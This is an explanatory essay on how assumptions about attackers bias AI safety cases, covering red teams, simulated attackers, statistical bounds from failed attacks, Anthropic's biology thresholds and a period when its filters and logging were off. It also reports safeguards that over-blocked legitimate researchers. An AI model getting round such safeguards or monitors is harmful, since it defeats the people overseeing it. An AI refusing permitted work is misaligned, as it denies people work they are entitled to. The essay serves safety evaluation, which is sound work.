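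A test can also overstate the threat because testers have advantages that most attackers lack. Testers may have a helpful-only model, permission to train it, expert colleagues and no risk of a ban. The test tasks can also be easier than real attacks. In Meta's tests every program contained a flaw, whereas Glazunov and Brand note that much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

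A failed test is more convincing when the testers have advantages over real attackers. If experts with a large budget and a helpful-only model can't get it to do a task, a novice with the public version probably can't either. But the novice might still fail at tasks where the experts succeed.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. In its example, GPT-4o and o1, both now old models, each answered 70 to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two models about equally dangerous.

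The risk also depends on what attackers already have. A laboratory with trained staff may need only one missing step from a model, while a novice given the same step still lacks equipment and materials. The AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their subject knowledge and the computing they can afford.

To account for these differences, testers could add their advantages one at a time and report when the dangerous ability first appears. If it appears with an ordinary prompt to the public model, almost anyone could use it. If it appears only after experts train a helpful-only version, the danger comes mainly from people who can train the model themselves, such as insiders, people who steal the weights, or anyone if the company publishes them.

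## How do errors about attackers bias a safety case?

A developer that fails to get anything dangerous out of a model still has to explain why the model is safe to release. A safety case sets out that explanation in a form that other people can check. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The *objective* defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. The *argument* breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the *evidence*, such as test results or expert opinion, supports those claims. The *scope* gives the conditions under which the argument holds, including who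 can use the system and how.

The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Anthropic took a similar approach when it released Claude Opus 4. It added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, even though it hadn't shown that the model would do so.

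*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the inability argument first and requires a safeguards argument once the model has dangerous capabilities. Both arguments depend on assumptions about attackers.

### What an inability argument assumes

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. The developer starts with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a "technical non-expert" who uses the AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses security puzzles as test tasks and sets the pass mark one skill level higher, at that of a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the AI can't raise the non-expert to that level, the developer concludes that this route poses no unacceptable risk.

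| Premise about attackers | Evidence the template offers |
|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest routes to serious harm | Published threat models, outside review |
| An attacker who would fail the test tasks would fail in a real attack | Expert opinion, experiments with people |
| The pass mark separates real levels of skill | Scores of unaided people on the same tasks |
| Participants are as skilled and determined as attackers | None, because the worked example is an automated test |
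| Attackers can't get much more out of the model than testers did | Records of the testers' methods, independent review, further training |

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer won't know to test for them. A state may have private data that would let it train the model better than the testers could. Evaluators may have a commercial reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

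The template treats each claim as true or false, but its developers suggest attaching probabilities in future. If each of the five premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

A model may not help most with the attacks that are most basic for a novice. This is another weakness in the premise about the easiest routes, because Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't help with the most basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A test with novices, who lack most of the rungs, could find no uplift from a model that supplies the last one a skilled team needs.

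### What a safeguards argument assumes

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests and pays a red team to get the protected model to answer them. This shows how much time it takes to get around the safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts that time into risk:

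$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after working for time $t$, and $f_T$ describes how long attackers are willing to continue. Safeguards lower $p(t)$ because the same progress takes longer. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected model and again with no AI model at all, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

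| Premise about attackers | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests resemble those attackers would make | Expert assessment |
| Red-team members are more competent than novices, with competitive resources and good incentives | Hiring for skill, large payments for success, no shares in the company |
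| The number of attempts per year is fixed | Expert assessment |
| Estimates of how long attackers continue err on the side of caution | Expert assessment |

The premise about the red team has the best support. Clymer and colleagues let its members choose the easiest requests and learn whether each answer was correct, advantages that a real novice wouldn't have. They also propose dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others motivated.

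Estimates of how many people try and how long they persist come entirely from experts, and these numbers can matter as much as the safeguards. Suppose a novice who works for ten weeks has a 10% chance of success, one who stops earlier has none, and safeguards double the time required. Experts estimate that out of 100 novices, 30 would last at least ten weeks and 5 would last twenty. By that estimate, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 3 to 0.5. But if 20 would actually last twenty weeks, the safeguards cut it only to 2. The estimate of the remaining risk would then be wrong by a factor of four, even if the red team measured the delay perfectly.

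The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is also doubtful. RAND's trial suggested that AI may keep novices motivated, and a model that seems helpful could attract people who would otherwise never have started. Lorenz and Fritz's two simulated panels differed almost twentyfold on how many ransomware attempts to expect, so replacing the human experts with models wouldn't settle the number.

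Developers also can't safely assume that only novices matter. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that several cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved scientific researchers. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, a definition that excludes most working scientists.

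### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic currently relies on both arguments for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so safety at that level depends on safeguards. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, which is an inability argument.

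In November 2026 it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. The scope of that judgement matters because Anthropic offers the model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Much of the evidence comes from exercises in which people had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

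Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what score would have shown that it had. Without a number fixed in advance, nobody can tell how close the model came. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method will predict a sudden change, because someone may find a way around the weaknesses that currently limit these models.

The exercises also make assumptions about attackers. A well-resourced weapons team could spend months on a problem, so exercises limited to 16 hours probably miss some of the danger. The teams also reported trouble with software and tools, which a serious attacker would fix. On the other hand, the participants' belief that they couldn't have managed without the model is weak evidence that they needed it, because they didn't try working without it.

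The evidence for the previous model was also weak. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but noted that it relied on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. They also worried that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

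The threshold has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons, and now requires AI to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic had earlier written that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds a lot like the old threshold. The new wording may be more precise, but it makes an inability argument easier to sustain even if the model hasn't changed.

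The same article also describes a safeguard failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that employed them couldn't have screened out even a CB-1 attacker. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised the risk level in its February assessment from "very low" to "low".

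Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of those firms, for example as a red-teamer. Making the simulated attackers more realistic wouldn't have exposed this gap, because testers decide where a simulated attacker starts, and Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms a source of risk.

### The direction of each error

Simulated attackers, volunteers and wargames can each mislead a safety case in a different way:

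| Error | Premise it affects | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Missing malice: models play selfish or deceitful people badly | Simulated attackers plan and choose goals as real ones would | Mostly hides danger, because real attackers may be subtler |
| Sameness: one model repeats the same few approaches | The test covers the approaches attackers would use | Hides danger |
| Fixed scenarios: the tester picks the target and goal | Test tasks represent real attacks | Hides the benefit of choosing a weak target, but exaggerates danger if the tester supplies information |
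| Over-cooperative simulated users | Malicious users react to refusals as the simulator does | Hides danger if the simulator accepts a refusal, exaggerates it if the simulator never leaves |
| Solo scores: the model takes the test alone | The score shows how much a person would gain | Exaggerates help to novices who can't use the answers, hides help to skilled users |
| Unmotivated volunteers | Participants try as hard as attackers | Mostly hides danger |
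| Aggressive wargame play | Estimates of how readily opponents attack or escalate are realistic | Exaggerates danger |

The entry for volunteers has some support outside the trials. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. We can't infer much from one success about how often such people succeed, since those who fail rarely become case studies. But even one success is a serious problem for an argument that depends on nobody like that succeeding.

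Errors in opposite directions sometimes cancel in a forecast, but only by luck, because nobody has measured most of these errors well enough to know their size. For example, if a simulator makes twice as many attempts as real attackers but each attempt is half as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes is still correct.

In an inability argument, overestimating attackers in one way usually can't make up for underestimating them in another, because the two errors affect different premises and every premise has to hold. For example, a simulator might make 1,000 attempts where a real attacker would make ten, but only try variations on one approach. The extra 990 attempts don't show what would happen if the attacker tried a different approach.

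Developers may also correct false alarms more often than false reassurances, because a false alarm can delay a release and so gives them a reason to look for the mistake. Even if a test's errors were balanced at first, this uneven correction would make the tested model look safer than it is. Reading transcripts of failed attacks as carefully as those of successful ones would help to prevent that bias.

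### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a simulated attacker makes 300 independent attempts on a model's safeguards and every one fails. To find a 95% upper bound on its success rate, one asks which rate $p$ would produce 300 straight failures only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the simulated attacker succeeds in at most about 1% of attempts. It wants to make the same claim about real attackers.

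Now suppose that 5% of real attempts use approaches the simulator never produces, and half of those succeed. Even if the bound holds for the other 95% of attempts, the overall bound becomes

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% \approx 3.5\%.$$

More testing doesn't solve this. After 3,000 failures, the bound on the simulator's own success rate would fall to about 0.1%, but the overall bound would still be 2.6%. It can never go below 2.5%, because simulated attempts provide no information about the missing approaches. If the developer's limit were 2%, the original test result would appear to be comfortably within it, but no number of further simulated attempts could show that real attackers' success rate is too.

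Exaggerating attackers' skill at some approaches doesn't make up for omitting others. With the same numbers, even if the simulator is far more skilled than real attackers at the approaches it uses, and they always fail with those approaches, real attackers still succeed 2.5% of the time overall.

Duplicate attempts also weaken the 1% figure. If the 300 attempts are ten copies each of 30 different attempts, the developer has only 30 independent failures. The bound on the simulator's success rate is then about 9.5%, and the overall bound rises to 11.5%.

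The 5% and the 50% are invented, and the right numbers could be much lower. But a developer who reports the 1% bound as a fact about real attackers is also guessing, because they assume that the missing approaches add nothing.

### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For current models, it focuses on three assumptions: that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are a good proxy for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development of a high-risk system would have to stop unless its assumptions held with very high probability.

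Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so applying the rule strictly could stop a lot of AI development. They accept that consequence, but a government that didn't would be tempted to approve weak justifications. Requiring assumptions to be listed is useful even without the power to stop development, because reviewers can't challenge an assumption they don't know about. The Frontier Model Forum also advises companies to state the assumptions in their threat models.

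Some companies already do part of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", and has a section on limitations.

A list of assumptions would be more useful if it gave each one a break-even point, the amount of error that would change the decision. In the example with 300 failures and a 2% limit, the safety case fails if more than about 2% of real attempts use approaches that are missing from the test and work half the time. Reviewers may not know the true share, but they can usefully debate whether it is above 2%.

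### Margins and human baselines

A safety margin allows for errors by setting the limit lower than seems necessary. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds so that attackers who get somewhat more out of a model than the testers did still can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues outline a margin that covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and software. After that year, the developer needs a new safety case.

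*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes another kind of margin, in which testers have access that attackers lack, such as access to a helpful-only model. This margin disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

Safety margins work best when the error is one of degree, for example when a real attacker is 20% better than the simulated one. There is no obvious margin for an attack route that nobody considered, such as getting hired as a contractor.

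Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that it had chosen a wider margin for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and that they would block some harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had already cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. If most of those blocks were mistakes, they had been hindering many legitimate researchers.

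Human baselines can replace some of the guesswork. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. The results depend heavily on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant effect on finishing the practical work. A safety case that relied on only one of these studies could reach the wrong conclusion.

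People could also help estimate how much a simulator misses. Evaluators could give humans and the simulator the same harmless practice target, then count the human attempts that used an approach the simulator never produced. If 5 of 100 did, the true share would probably be between 2% and 11%. Showing that the share is below 2% would take about 150 human attempts with no new approaches, which a large developer could afford. The estimate would be too low if real criminals are more inventive than the people hired, but it would still be much better than assuming the share is zero.

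### Outside evaluators and monitoring

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to accept a convenient assumption. The nonprofit METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. Outside evaluators could examine assumptions about attackers in the same way.

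Even an outside evaluator will probably miss the same approaches as the company if they test the model with the same kind of simulated attacker. Evaluators would add more by having people play the attacker, or by looking for routes that the developer's threat model leaves out.

Of these remedies, only monitoring after release can supply evidence about real attackers. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer keeps a red team working throughout the release and responds within a month if risk is about to pass the limit. This matters because thousands of users will find methods that a small team missed, and one person can share a method with everyone else. In their simulation, risk takes three months to reach the limit after someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards, so a one-month response is fast enough.

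That result assumes that the news doesn't prompt more people to attack. After the PHP2Shell flaws became public, there were millions of attempts within days. A biological attack would take much longer to carry out, so a month may be enough. But Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach works poorly for harms that happen quickly. Goemans and colleagues add that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable model, even if monitoring gives it a reason to.

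Monitoring can also fail at the same time as the safeguards it is meant to check. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that turned off the biology filters also turned off logging, so no reviewer received an alert. Monitoring is of little use once a model's weights are public.

### Better than no simulated attacker?

Critics have long argued that safety cases in other industries give a false sense of assurance, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. A simulated attacker could make this worse by adding a precise number to a weak argument. But a developer without a simulated attacker still has to decide whether to release its AI model, based on some idea of what attackers can do. Clymer and colleagues defend their own rough model by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

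A simulated attack provides the strongest evidence when it succeeds. If the attacker gets a protected model to give dangerous help, the safeguards have a flaw, even if no real criminal would behave as the attacker did. The developer can then fix the flaw and run the attack again at little cost. Barnett and Thiergart note more generally that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do.

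A failure is worth something too, as long as the developer knows how good the simulated attacker is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safeguards have a serious hole, and the simulated attacker would find it 60% of the time. The test then has a 12% chance of revealing a hole that the developer can fix. If it finds nothing, the chance that a hole exists falls to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.40}{0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80} \approx 9\%.$$

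The developer is better off in either case, but the danger is overconfidence. A developer who believes that the simulated attacker finds 99% of holes would put the remaining chance of a hole at about 0.25%, and might release a model that it would have held back at 9%.

Developers could estimate the simulated attacker's detection rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the safeguards and counting how many it finds. The estimate would probably be too high, since people can only plant the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.
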